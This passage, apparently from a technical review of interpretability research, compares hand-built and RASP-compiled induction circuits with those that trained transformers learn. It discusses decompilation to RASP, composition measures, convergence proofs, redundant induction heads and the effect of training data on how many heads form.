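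The number of dimensions grows quickly for longer patterns. To match the last two tokens instead of one, a Tracr program has to combine them into a single variable with 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible values, once for the keys and once for the queries, which adds 5,000 dimensions. A person building the circuit by hand could store one more preceding token, in 50 extra dimensions, and add the two QK matrices together. A position that matches both tokens then scores 2, and all others score at most 1. Lindner and colleagues describe this method, with a start token scoring 1.5, but left it out of the compiler because it does not extend to every logical combination. For "or", the same sum gives 2 to a position that meets both conditions and 1 to a position that meets only one, and a large attention scale then suppresses the position that meets only one.

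### Two different successors

The induction program fails when two different tokens have followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In the sequence `a b … a c … a`, `match` marks the positions of both `b` and `c`, and `aggregate` returns their average. In the compiled circuit, the output block contains 0.5 of `b` and 0.5 of `c`, which is not one of the 50 permitted values. Lindner and colleagues therefore allow one-hot values only if the head never selects more than one position.

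This restriction excludes many ordinary inputs. In nearly a third of 20-token sequences drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50, some token appears at least three times, so its third occurrence has two earlier matches. The program still gives the right answer if the same token follows both matches, but in random sequences the two following tokens usually differ.

The error would be harder to notice if tokens were numbers instead of one-hot vectors. If a is 1, b is 2 and so on, the average of b and c is 2.5, which matches no token, but the average of b and d is 3, which is c, even if c has never followed a.

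The same tie is a sensible result in the hand-built circuit, which outputs probabilities, but an error in RASP, where programs must return a definite value. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation of RASP, since circuits in real language models often raise or lower token probabilities.

A program that has to return one token needs a rule for choosing a match:

- *Take the largest index.* In RASP-L, a program can aggregate by taking the maximum of the selected values instead of their mean. Applied to `indices`, this finds the latest match, and a further `select` retrieves the token there. For a b a c a, the matches are at indices 1 and 3, so the result is c. Applied directly to the tokens, the maximum would return whichever token has the higher number in the vocabulary.
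- *Number the occurrences.* Weiss and colleagues match brackets by numbering them and looking for the number just before the current one. An induction program could do the same with tokens. The third a would then look for the successor of the second a. This takes an extra head to do the counting.
- *Rank the matches.* They also propose an operation called `select_best`, which keeps only the selected position with the highest score. It is not part of RASP, but in their bracket task it would save a layer and two heads.

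The problem also affects longer tasks that use induction at each step. To copy a sequence of distinct tokens, a model can repeatedly find the token it has just written in the original and output the one that follows it. If tokens repeat, the token just written no longer identifies a single place in the original. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that copying distinct tokens has a RASP-L program and that transformers learn to do it in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. For copying in general, no such program is known, and transformers have difficulty generalizing to longer inputs.

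### Do trained transformers follow RASP programs?

Weiss and colleagues compared their programs with trained transformers on eight tasks, none of which was induction. For each task, they used the program to work out how many layers and heads were enough, then trained four transformers of that size on correct outputs alone. They compared attention patterns by eye.

| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Best accuracy | Attention matches the program? |
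|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence | 2, 1 | 99.99% | Partly |
| Count each token, with a start token | 1, 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Count each token, without a start token | 1, 2 | 99.97% | No |
| Count tokens that share a frequency | 2, 2 | 99.58% | No |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96% | No |
| Order tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 95.99% | No |
| Check brackets of one type | 2, 1 | 99.67% | No |
| Check brackets of two types | 3, 1 | 99.85% | No |

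Most of the trained transformers performed their tasks almost perfectly, so the programs gave good estimates of a sufficient transformer size. But the trained attention clearly matched the program's in only one task, the only one with a single head. The match was partial for reversal. In the second layer, the trained head attended from each position to the opposite end of the sequence, exactly as in the program. In the first layer, the program attends equally to all positions to calculate the length, whereas the trained head favoured the last position, possibly because its index already gives the length.

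The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but trained transformers with one layer still averaged 99.0 per cent accuracy, and 99.9 per cent with twice as many heads. Their attention was fairly uniform. Weiss and colleagues suggest that these models counted how often each token occurred and worked out the sorted order from the counts, which is possible because the alphabet is limited. Reversal did need its second layer. Without it, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 per cent.

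They also trained transformers on three of the tasks with an added penalty for attention that differed from the program's. All three reached at least 99 per cent accuracy with attention similar to the program's. So a trained transformer can carry out these programs, even though training on outputs alone led to different attention.

High accuracy at some lengths can also hide a difference that appears only at others. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers on three tasks with very short RASP programs: copying strings of a's and b's, swapping the two letters, and reversing the strings. The training strings fell within a narrow range of lengths, such as 31 to 40, and the models failed almost completely on longer ones. When copying or swapping, they usually started correctly but stopped too early. The reversal models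 had only one layer, while the RASP program needs two, so their failure is less surprising.

### What the compiler adds

Some features of the compiled circuit would appear in any direct translation of the program's four lines. The circuit has two attention steps because `match` uses `prev`. The first step compares positions, the second compares tokens, and both copy token identities.

However, induction can be written as more than one RASP program. Pointer arithmetic, the alternative mechanism, gives the same output when there is one match but fails differently when there are several. In the sequence a b a c a, the earlier a's are at indices 0 and 2. The program averages these to get 1, adds one, and copies the token at index 2, which is another a.

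Other features come from Tracr:

- *Orthogonality.* The 20 position dimensions have no function after layer 1, but no other variable can use them. Lindner and colleagues removed some of this waste by compressing compiled models with gradient descent.
- *Sparsity.* The matrices are nearly empty because each value has its own axis. Rotating the residual stream would fill them with non-zero numbers.
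- *Hard attention.* RASP selects a position or does not, and Tracr approximates this with its scores of 100. The same algorithm could run with a smaller scale and some error.
- *No spare heads.* Tracr builds one head for each `select` and `aggregate` pair in this program. If either head is removed, no other head can replace it.

Another compiler makes some of these choices differently. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) programmed a transformer to continue patterns from a single example. For instance, given a passive sentence and a rewritten form of it, the network rewrites a second sentence in the same way. Part of the mechanism resembles an induction circuit. Some layers bring information from the previous position to the current one, and later layers use it to search for earlier occurrences of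 the current symbol.

This network also keeps its variables in separate parts of the residual stream, but it has no MLP layers because it only copies symbols. A query can specify several variables at once, which Tracr permits only after combining them into one. A query can match particular symbols or abstract categories, such as a symbol's role in the pattern. Attention is fully discrete, and if several positions match, the network attends only to either the leftmost or the rightmost, so it never averages b and c. Smolensky and colleagues present this as a result about what transformers can compute, and leave open whether training would produce anything similar.

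## When does training arrive at the constructed circuit?

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found early evidence that training can produce the constructed circuit. They used the weights of their two-layer models to measure which heads take input from other heads and whether those heads match and copy tokens.

If an earlier head writes in directions that a later head's keys read, then multiplying the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix gives a large result. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured K-composition as

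‖W_QK W_OVᵀ‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. They compared this ratio with its value for random matrices, because it can be small even in a perfect circuit. The hand-built circuit for 50 tokens and 20 positions scores 0.14, random matrices of the same size score about 0.08, and two heads that use separate blocks score 0. In the trained model, most pairs of heads showed little composition. The clearest exceptions were second-layer heads whose keys read from a previous-token head, and these heads also attended like induction heads.

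Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test for copying. Multiplying the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices gives a table with one row and one column per token. It shows how attending to each token changes every logit. In the textbook circuit this table is a positive multiple of the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are positive. The table of match scores between the current token and the recorded previous token has the same form. Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by Σλ / Σ|λ|, which is 1 when every eigenvalue λ is positive and real. The induction heads scored high on both tables.

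A high score shows that a head copies on average, but the head may not copy every token. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, a table with rows (−1, 2) and (−4, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3. Both are positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. More recent work replaces the learned weights with the idealised ones and checks whether the predictions stay the same.

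### Recovering a program from trained weights

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* reverses what Tracr does. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with MLP layers and normalisation, and converted each one into a program. They used a dialect of RASP in which `aggregate` applies softmax attention, as a transformer does. The conversion has three steps:

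1. *Separate the variables.* Everything in the residual stream starts as a token, a position or the output of an MLP layer, and may then pass through one or more heads. The program has a separate variable for each such path, even where the paths overlap in the model's residual stream. Each QK matrix becomes a set of tables, one for each pair of variables that the head compares. The program's outputs are exactly the same as the transformer's, provided a fixed linear map can replace the normalisation.
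2. *Prune.* The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so a model with four layers and four heads per layer corresponds to a program of 16,201,616 lines. The researchers give each connection a trainable gate and reward closing gates, with a penalty if the predictions drift from the original model's. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the signal. They prune in stages, so they never have to write out the full program.
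3. *Simplify.* Where they can, they replace the remaining tables with simple rules such as `k == q` and `k == q - 1`.

On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the 16-million-line program shrank to three lines.

The researchers count a conversion as successful if the program and the model make the same predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position scored in training. This standard is strict for long outputs. If errors were independent, a program would have to agree with the model on about 99.9 per cent of individual tokens to pass on strings of 75 tokens.

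The match with the textbook circuit came from copying strings in which no token repeats, such as 14 23 6 9. The model reads the string and a separator, then writes the string out again. A two-layer model with one head per layer yielded a program with the same two attention steps as the four-line RASP version of induction. The program also needs special rules to start after the separator and a bias to stop at the end. The researchers could replace every table in this program with a simple rule, but across all their programs they managed this for only 34 per cent of the attention tables.

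The trained circuit matches the hand-built one in its graph and in what each head does, but the raw weights differ. One reason is that the model has only 64 dimensions, while three separate blocks for its 150 ordinary tokens would need 450.

### How often does this happen?

The researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to the longer inputs, and the researchers recovered programs for all eight. On the other three (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols), no model generalised, and converting the models to programs failed. Models also generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. The conversion succeeded for nine of those 14. For the other five, a linear map could not replace the normalisation.

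For each task, the researchers kept the model that generalised best across a grid of 108 combinations of size, learning rate and dropout. The counts therefore show that training can produce a short program, but not how often it does. The copying task gives a better idea of how much depends on the run:

| Model trained on unique copying | Accuracy, up to 50 tokens | 51–100 | 101–150 | Program recovered? |
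|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 1 head each, step 1,100 | 26.3% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Same, step 1,200 | 92.5% | 44.2% | 0.4% | No |
| Same, step 1,300 | 99.4% | 93.7% | 50.8% | No |
| Same, step 1,400 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 81.0% | No |
| Same, end of training | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
| 4 layers, 4 heads each | 100% | 8.3% | 0% | No |

Extra capacity did not bring the larger model closer to the textbook circuit. Any two of its layers could have contained that circuit, and it copied perfectly at the lengths it was trained on. But it failed completely on the longest strings, which a circuit with exact matching would have copied.

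The outcome also depends on the random seed. Of ten two-layer models that differed only in their seed, seven generalised, and the conversion succeeded for seven. The seven successful conversions produced three different programs, although models with the same pruned graph had similar tables (average correlation 0.94).

A failed conversion is weaker evidence than a successful one. At step 1,400, the two-layer model already copied 99.9 per cent of the shorter strings, so it may well have had working previous-token and induction heads. The method could not recover them because the model still relied on its normalisation. Generalisation and conversion did not always occur together on other tasks either. When the strings had repeated tokens but no repeated pairs, all ten seeds generalised but only seven yielded programs. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalised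 by the researchers' standard, but two yielded programs.

The failures may have happened because the programs had to reproduce a model's erratic errors on long inputs. The researchers tested this on six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor at the longest lengths. When they required agreement only up to 50 tokens, the conversion worked for three models. It still failed for the other three, so a model can be accurate on every length it was trained on without having a short program that this method can find.

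### Two programs for matching pairs

If tokens repeat but neighbouring pairs do not, a model has to match the last two tokens to predict the next one. Tracr has to combine both tokens into a single variable, but a person building the circuit by hand can store them separately and add two match scores.

Training produced both kinds of program in two-layer models with four heads per layer. In one program, the first layer retrieves the two preceding tokens, and an MLP layer combines them with the current token into a variable with one value for every possible triple, or 4,096 values for 16 symbols. The second layer attends to a triple whose first two tokens match the last two of the current triple, and copies its third token. A checkpoint from step 3,300, with the same architecture and settings, yielded a program that uses only attention. In the dialect these programs are written in, a head that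 has to meet two conditions at once adds their scores, as a person writing the circuit by hand would.

Both programs copied well. The final version of the one with triples solved 92 per cent of the inputs, and the attention-only version solved 99 per cent. Even when a trained model matches a construction, the task alone may not determine which construction it matches.

### Selecting a position by its distance

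Training can also arrive at a constructed circuit with more than two layers. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies sequences in which each token depends on a single earlier token, a fixed number of places back. This number, the lag, varies between sequences, while the probabilities linking the two tokens stay the same. A model must infer the lag from the sequence and use it to predict the next token.

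They construct a three-layer attention-only transformer for this task. Suppose the lag is either 1 or 2:

1. *Compare the lags at each position.* The first layer's QK matrix contains the logarithms of the transition probabilities, plus a large bonus for positions at a permitted lag. Softmax turns the logarithms back into probabilities. If the token one place back leads to the current token with probability 0.6, and the token two places back does so with probability 0.2, the head gives them 0.75 and 0.25 of its attention.
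2. *Average over the sequence.* The second layer has one head for each possible lag and averages these weights over all positions so far. The averages might be 0.7 for lag 1 and 0.3 for lag 2.
3. *Select and copy.* The third layer uses the averages as attention scores, multiplied by a scale β. When β = 10, lag 1 gets 98 per cent of the attention, and the head copies the token at that distance. The output layer then applies the transition probabilities to it.

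The construction is close to the best possible method but not identical to it. An ideal predictor would weight each lag by the probability of the whole sequence under that lag, which means multiplying probabilities. The construction averages normalised probabilities instead. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that in certain cases the construction's predictions still converge to those based on the most likely lag as the sequence grows.

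The constructed model performed as well as standard and disentangled transformers trained from scratch, and their attention maps showed the same patterns as its own. Two-layer attention-only models could not solve the task.

This agreement covers outputs and attention patterns, the first two of the four levels, but doesn't establish whether the weights match. D'Angelo and colleagues give more than one construction. When there are two possible lags, for example, a version with a single head in the second layer needs no more data than the version with several. The third-layer head also selects a token by distance, without matching the current token to an earlier occurrence, so it doesn't perform induction in the sense used here.

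### Learning in a few coordinates

Rotating the residual stream changes a model's weights but not what it computes, which makes weights hard to compare between models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* avoids this problem by multiplying the weight matrices by the embeddings. The resulting tables show how strongly one position attends to another, or one token to another, and rotation does not change them.

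The researchers first did this for a standard attention-only transformer with two layers, one head per layer, 32 tokens and 32 positions. The task was to read a list of item–label pairs and give the label of a repeated item. One line of large values dominated each table:

- In the first layer, the line was next to the diagonal of the position table, so each position attended to the one before. This is the matrix S of the hand-built circuit.
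- In the second layer, it was the diagonal of the table comparing the current token with the token that the first head had retrieved.
- In the output layer, it was the diagonal of the table for tokens that the second head had retrieved.

The hand-built circuit has the same three patterns. The trained tables also contain some low-level noise, which the researchers attribute partly to the random starting weights and to training on random samples. This is the closest match in weights among the comparisons here.

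To explain this structure, they analyse a disentangled version of the model. If each item, label and positional vector has D dimensions, this version has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 when D = 64. They prove that, under certain conditions, only 19 numbers change during training, however large D is.

The proof relies on symmetry. If rotating all the item and label vectors in the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, the average gradient must also stay the same under every such rotation. The only matrices that every rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity, so training can change a D × D block of weights that compares items with items only by adding a multiple of the identity, which one number describes. A block that compares items with positions must stay at zero. Position blocks can have two numbers, because each label's positional vector is a fixed rearrangement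 of its item's, and the model can learn to undo the rearrangement. In total, training can change 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large, one for each step of the induction circuit. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the circuit emerged in much the same way, but slightly sooner.

The 19 numbers also include those needed for pointer arithmetic. One lets the query attend to its earlier occurrence, another matches the position retrieved there with the label's position, and the output number is the same one K-composition uses. The model could therefore have learned pointer arithmetic, but it learned K-composition, perhaps partly because of the self-matching that weakens the hand-built pointer version.

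When training can change only the three numbers, they provably always emerge in a particular order. The total time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it.

### From 19 coordinates to 28

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* extends this approach to a family of tasks that includes longer patterns and chains of lookups. It also keeps the ordinary residual stream, in which heads add their outputs. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the paper describes learning with 28 coordinates, each of which stands for one elementary operation:

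| Part of the model | Choices | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | Match the same token, a token's memorised partner, the same position or the previous position | 4 |
| Second-layer attention | The same four, with the query and the key each read from either the original embeddings or the first head's output | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
| Output layer | Output a token or its memorised partner, with the token read from any of four places | 2 × 4 = 8 |

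Learning concentrated on four of the 28 directions. Three are the parts of the textbook circuit. The fourth outputs the current token's partner, memorised through in-weights learning. Ablation confirmed these roles, since the first three alone were enough for prediction from the context and the fourth alone was enough for prediction from memory. A model whose weights were moved back onto these four directions after every training step learned in much the same way as the unrestricted model.

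The theory makes several assumptions about the model and the data:

- Token and position embeddings are orthonormal, which means that they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
- The query and key matrices form a single learnable matrix.
- The value maps, which determine where each head writes, are fixed and send the output of each head to its own orthogonal subspace.
- Tokens are interchangeable apart from their memorised partners, and relevant blocks of text appear at random offsets.
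- Each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data.

The first and third assumptions fix much of what a person would choose when building the circuit by hand. Orthonormal embeddings make exact matching possible, and the fixed value maps serve the same purpose as the separate blocks. Training still has to determine where each head attends and what the output layer uses. The paper sketches an extension to learned value maps.

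The main theorem is that the set of weights described by the 28 coordinates is invariant, so a model that starts in this set stays there. A model that starts elsewhere may not move towards the set, and one that starts just outside it might even move away. The researchers say that they have not proved attraction, but they observed it in experiments, where ordinary models became more aligned with the set as they trained. The earlier proof with 19 numbers does not need attraction because it starts every weight at zero, which is already in the set.

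The coordinates can also help find circuits. The researchers trained deeper attention-only models with one head per layer on two-hop induction, in which a model that has seen a b and b c has to answer a with c. They described the trained weights in these coordinates and removed every coordinate that did not affect performance. The remaining circuits used the necessary operations and a few extra ones that reduced attention to irrelevant tokens and made the models slightly more accurate.

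### What convergence proofs fix in advance

Other proofs show that training arrives at an induction circuit when the parts are trained in a set order. *Birth of a Transformer* shows that three gradient steps are enough to recover its construction in a simplified setting. The first step changes the second head's output matrix, the second changes the same head's key matrix, and the third changes the first head's key matrix. The embeddings are random and fixed, and each step leaves the other matrices unchanged. The order matters because each step creates the signal that the next one needs. For example, once the second head can copy tokens, attending to the right position reduces the error, so the next step can train that head's key matrix.

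This explains how gradient descent can find the circuit without a person specifying each weight. But the proof fixes the order in which the matrices change, so it leaves out how they interact when they change together, as they do in ordinary training. The coordinate approach allows the attention and output matrices to change together but makes stronger assumptions about symmetry. Neither approach proves that a standard transformer will converge to the textbook circuit when it starts from random weights and every matrix is free to change.

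### What the successful cases have in common

The clearest matches come from models with two layers and one head per layer, where only one pair of heads can form the circuit. With three layers there are three possible pairs, and the starting weights influence which pair forms the circuit. A larger model also has more ways to predict its training data correctly without the textbook circuit, as the four-layer copying model did.

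In the copying experiments and the item–label task, training scored the model only where copying from the context gave the answer, so no other task competed for the same heads or logits. When the model can also answer some queries from memorised pairs, there is less pressure to learn induction.

The proofs assume that tokens are interchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves the task unchanged, so one rule for all tokens is the natural solution. The number tokens in the copying task are similar, since each is equally likely to follow a given one. In text, however, tokens such as "Nathan" and "of" differ in how often they occur, what follows them and how much copying them improves a model's predictions.

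A model copying a string without repeats never has to choose between two earlier occurrences of the current token. The hand-built and compiled circuits handle that choice differently, so these tasks avoid the inputs on which the definition of induction is unsettled.

The copying experiments shifted the position numbers at random, and the theory with 28 coordinates assumes random offsets between blocks, so a model cannot learn that the answer is always at a particular position. It has to use relative position in the first layer and token identity in the second, as the construction does.

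Closely matching the architecture to the construction seems less important. The proofs require merged matrices, fixed value maps or a disentangled residual stream, but the copying model was a small standard transformer with learned value matrices, MLP layers and normalisation. Pruning showed that its predictions hardly depended on anything outside the two-head program.

The two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues met few of these conditions. They had many heads per layer and learned from text, in which tokens differ in frequency and often have several earlier matches. K-composition with a previous-token head still appeared, so the central connection can form in less favourable conditions. The rest of the circuit matched the textbook version less closely, with several induction heads instead of one.

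## Where do trained models add duplicate heads and extra routes?

Elhage and colleagues' text-trained models have several induction heads, but each might copy a different kind of token, so their number alone does not show that any is redundant. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a task that needs only one induction head, and their models still developed several.

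### Eight heads for a one-head task

Each sequence in the task contains two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image from the same class as one of them. The model has to give the matching label, so the answer to A 0 B 1 A is 0. The images show handwritten characters from 50 classes, and a separate, fixed network converts them into vectors. Each sequence uses two of five labels, assigned at random, so the model cannot memorise which label belongs to which image.

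The trained models were attention-only, with two layers, eight heads per layer and 64 dimensions. At first, a model learned only to pick one of the two labels in the context, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

The researchers used two held-out sets to test whether the model had learned a general rule. One contained 100 new image classes, to test matching. The other contained pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, to test copying. (Five labels make ten pairs, and training used eight.) The loss fell on both sets as well, so the model had not simply memorised its 78,400 training sequences.

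The researchers defined a head's induction strength as the attention that the query gives to the correct label minus the attention it gives to the incorrect one. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction. Head 3 was the first to develop and the strongest. The researchers then removed heads from the trained model:

| Second-layer heads left active | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
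| All except Head 3 | about 98% |
| All except one of the others | almost unchanged |
| Head 3 only | about 98% |
| Head 2 only | 75% |
| Head 5 only | 65% |

Head 3 can almost solve the task alone, and so can the other seven heads together. But removing heads one at a time makes those seven look useless and Head 3 look almost useless, because all the heads add to the same logits. Suppose three heads each raise the correct label's logit by 3 relative to the incorrect one. Together they create a gap of 9, which gives the correct label a probability of 99.99 per cent if we ignore all other labels. Without one of the heads, the gap is 6 and the probability is 99.8 per cent. With only one head, the gap is 3 and the probability is 95 per cent. The correct label is the most likely in all three cases, so accuracy would not show the difference. In the trained model, when the researchers switched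 heads back on in order of strength, each one lowered the loss, whether or not they included Head 3.

Removing Head 3 did not change the output of the seven weaker heads, because heads in the same layer cannot read one another's output. The seven heads' combined output was already enough for 98 per cent accuracy.

### Several routes into each head

The first layer had three previous-token heads. To trace which induction heads they feed, Singh and colleagues left one head active in each layer and measured how well that pair could find the right label. They found six working connections:

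| Previous-token head (layer 1) | Induction heads it feeds (layer 2) |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | Head 3 |
| Head 2 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | Heads 1 and 3 |

The strongest pair, Head 2 in the first layer and Head 3 in the second, reached 90 per cent accuracy. As with the induction heads, removing the previous-token heads one at a time was misleading, because it made only Head 2 seem to matter.

The other five heads in the first layer mattered too, because the second-layer heads also copied information that these five had added (V-composition). The researchers separated this route from K-composition with two kinds of ablation. In one, they recorded the second layer's attention in a normal run, removed some first-layer heads, and forced the second layer to keep its recorded attention. Any loss of accuracy then came from changes in the values. In the other, they kept the recorded values and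 let the attention change.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention kept | Accuracy with values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (1, 2 and 5) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The three previous-token heads determine where the induction heads attend, and the other five affect what they copy. The textbook circuit lacks the second route, but the model depends on it, since accuracy falls to 34 per cent without it.

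With attention fixed, removing only the five heads that aren't previous-token heads did more damage than removing all eight. The previous-token heads' output therefore seems to interfere with copying when nothing offsets it. Singh and colleagues saw a similar effect in individual second-layer heads, some of which performed better when their attention was fixed and a previous-token head was removed. The hand-built circuit prevents this interference by using separate blocks.

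The composition measure of Elhage and colleagues, which uses only the weights, also identified the most important connections in this model. It ranked first-layer Head 2 high for keys and first-layer Head 6 high for values. But it was much noisier than the ablations for the other connections.

A head can also help by attending to the wrong label. When the researchers fixed one head's attention on the wrong label throughout training, the model learned to copy both labels from the context and then subtract the wrong one. Such "anti-induction" heads sometimes formed without intervention when the task had only two labels. With five labels, imperfect versions of this mechanism worked less well on new pairs of labels, which may be why the mechanism did not form naturally.

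### Help during training and need afterwards

To test whether the duplicate heads were necessary, Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same starting weights with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, and repeated this for each head. Every version reached the same near-perfect training performance, but the loss dropped later than in the full model. When they kept Head 3 and any one other head, the loss followed almost the same course as in the full model. Extra heads therefore speed up learning, and the second head provides most of the speedup.

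The finished model uses its duplicate heads for its last two percentage points of accuracy, although a model trained without them would not need them. Head 3 reaches near-perfect accuracy if it is the only second-layer head during training. In the model trained with all eight second-layer heads, Head 3 reaches about 98 per cent when the others are switched off, and gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. So training with the other heads left Head 3 slightly worse on its own.

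The reason extra heads speed up learning is less certain. Singh and colleagues found that an induction circuit has three parts that depend on one another during training: the previous-token step in the first layer, the matching step and the copying step. They showed this by "clamping", or fixing part of the computation at its ideal result throughout training. The loss fell smoothly from the start when they clamped everything except copying, but it still stayed flat for a while and then fell abruptly when two or more parts had to develop together.

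A toy model illustrates why a circuit with more interdependent parts starts learning more slowly. The model learns three vectors whose product must match a target. If all three start near zero and move a small distance ε in the right direction, the loss falls by an amount proportional to ε³. With two vectors, the drop is proportional to ε². For ε = 0.1, ε³ is 0.001 and ε² is 0.01.

Duplicates may help because eight heads in each layer give 64 possible pairs, some of which will start closer to a working circuit than others. The experiments do not prove this, but they show that the starting weights matter. When the researchers gave a new second layer the finished first layer from an earlier run, the second layer learned much faster if that run had begun from the same starting weights. First-layer heads from other runs worked equally well in their own models, but they wrote their output in directions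 that the new second layer was not set up to read.

The extra value route may also speed up learning. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token throughout training had little effect on the timing, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads normally make copying easier to learn, and that this constraint prevents them from doing so.

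### Do later heads correct earlier ones?

Singh and colleagues considered whether the eight heads might instead divide the task, with heads that form later learning to correct the mistakes of those that formed earlier. If so, a later head should do better than its own average on the sequences that Head 3 gets wrong. Head 5's accuracy was lower on those sequences, at 56 per cent compared with 65 per cent overall, which suggests that they are harder for every head.

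A test of copying gave some support to the idea. The researchers gave each head perfect attention, so any remaining errors came from copying. Head 3's errors were concentrated on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5, which formed later, almost never failed on those two. However, Head 3 made only 58 errors in this test, and Head 1 was the only later head that did better than its own average on those 58 sequences. The researchers regard the evidence as mixed.

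The same test showed that most of the heads copy imperfectly. Even with perfect attention, Head 7 alone gave the correct label only 71 per cent of the time. The model therefore combines several imperfect copies instead of relying on one exact copy.

### Three circuits in a three-layer model

In the models above, every circuit used the same two layers. With a third layer, the circuit itself can be in different places. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* examines a model with three layers and one head in each, so that three pairs of heads could form an induction circuit:

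- *Layers 1 and 2.* The first head finds the previous token, and the second matches and copies.
- *Layers 1 and 3.* The first head finds the previous token, and the third matches and copies.
- *Layers 2 and 3.* The second head finds the previous token, and the third matches and copies.

The researchers trained several thousand of these models on sequences of four token pairs followed by a query. They restricted the weights to the seven coordinates that the three circuits use. Five coordinates started at zero. The other two, which let the second head match using the first head's output and the third head match using the second's, started at random strengths between 0 and 0.6. After training, the researchers measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

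Each of the three circuits became dominant in some models, depending on the two starting values. As expected, a strong connection between layers 2 and 3 favoured the circuit in those layers. But a strong connection between layers 1 and 2 favoured the circuit in layers 1 and 3, even though that circuit does not use the connection. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both connections to start strong, although it uses only one of them.

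The boundaries between the winning regions help to explain this. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 had a sharp boundary with each of the others, so a small change in the starting weights could change the winner. The boundary between the circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 was blurred, because both use a previous-token head in layer 1 and strengthening it helps both. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the layer 2 head to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs that head to find the match. The researchers suggest that a strong start for the circuit in layers 2 and 3 can hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, and so indirectly help the one in layers 1 and 2.

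Assigning each model to a single circuit can hide redundancy. A model near the blurred boundary could contain both circuits that start in layer 1, with a shared previous-token head and two induction heads, but it would still be counted as having only one of them. The restriction to seven coordinates also rules out pointer arithmetic and V-composition, so an ordinary three-layer model has more than three possible outcomes.

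### Extra operations inside a head

A model can also add operations without adding heads, because one QK matrix can combine several comparisons. The same paper found this in two five-layer models trained on two-hop induction, which chains two lookups. In each model, four operations formed the expected circuit: a previous-token step, two matching steps and an output step. The rest were "aiding" operations, which reduce attention to irrelevant tokens.

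| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Essential and aiding operations | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| The four essential operations only | 59.4% | 71.9% |
| Number of aiding operations | 3 | 1 |

The paper's main text calls the gain in accuracy marginal, but these figures from its appendix show a large gain. The second model's aiding operation is easier to interpret. It gives a negative score to positions that hold the same token as the current position. The next link in the chain is rarely at one of these positions, so lowering those scores leaves more attention for the position that holds the link.

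A hand-built circuit gets a similar benefit by raising the attention scale, which suppresses every non-match at once. The trained models instead used moderate scales and lowered particular scores. The aiding operations may not be indispensable, because the researchers removed them without retraining, and the four remaining operations kept strengths that had developed alongside them. A model trained without aiding operations might have learned a larger scale, just as Head 3 did better when it trained alone.

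The two models also differed in their essential operations. The second compared token identities at both matching steps, while the first used positions for one of them.

### How training data changes the number of heads

The number of induction heads also depends on how much the training data rewards induction. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning*, using a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. They first estimated how each head would respond if a given token in the training text had slightly more weight. From these estimates they found the tokens most closely connected with the induction circuit, which were mainly tokens that continue a repeated pattern. In a biomedical abstract, for example, these included parts of rare technical terms from their second appearance onwards.

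They then trained new models in which errors on these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four random seeds for each setting:

- With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed.
- With the normal weight, models typically had one induction head and sometimes two.
- With a weight of 4, they often had three.

Higher weights also made the heads form sooner and attend more strongly to the matching position. Sixteen models are too few to establish an exact relationship, and any count depends on how strong a head must be to qualify. But all sixteen had the same architecture, so the number of induction heads depends partly on the data. In a hand-built circuit, by contrast, the builder sets the number of heads before the circuit processes any data.

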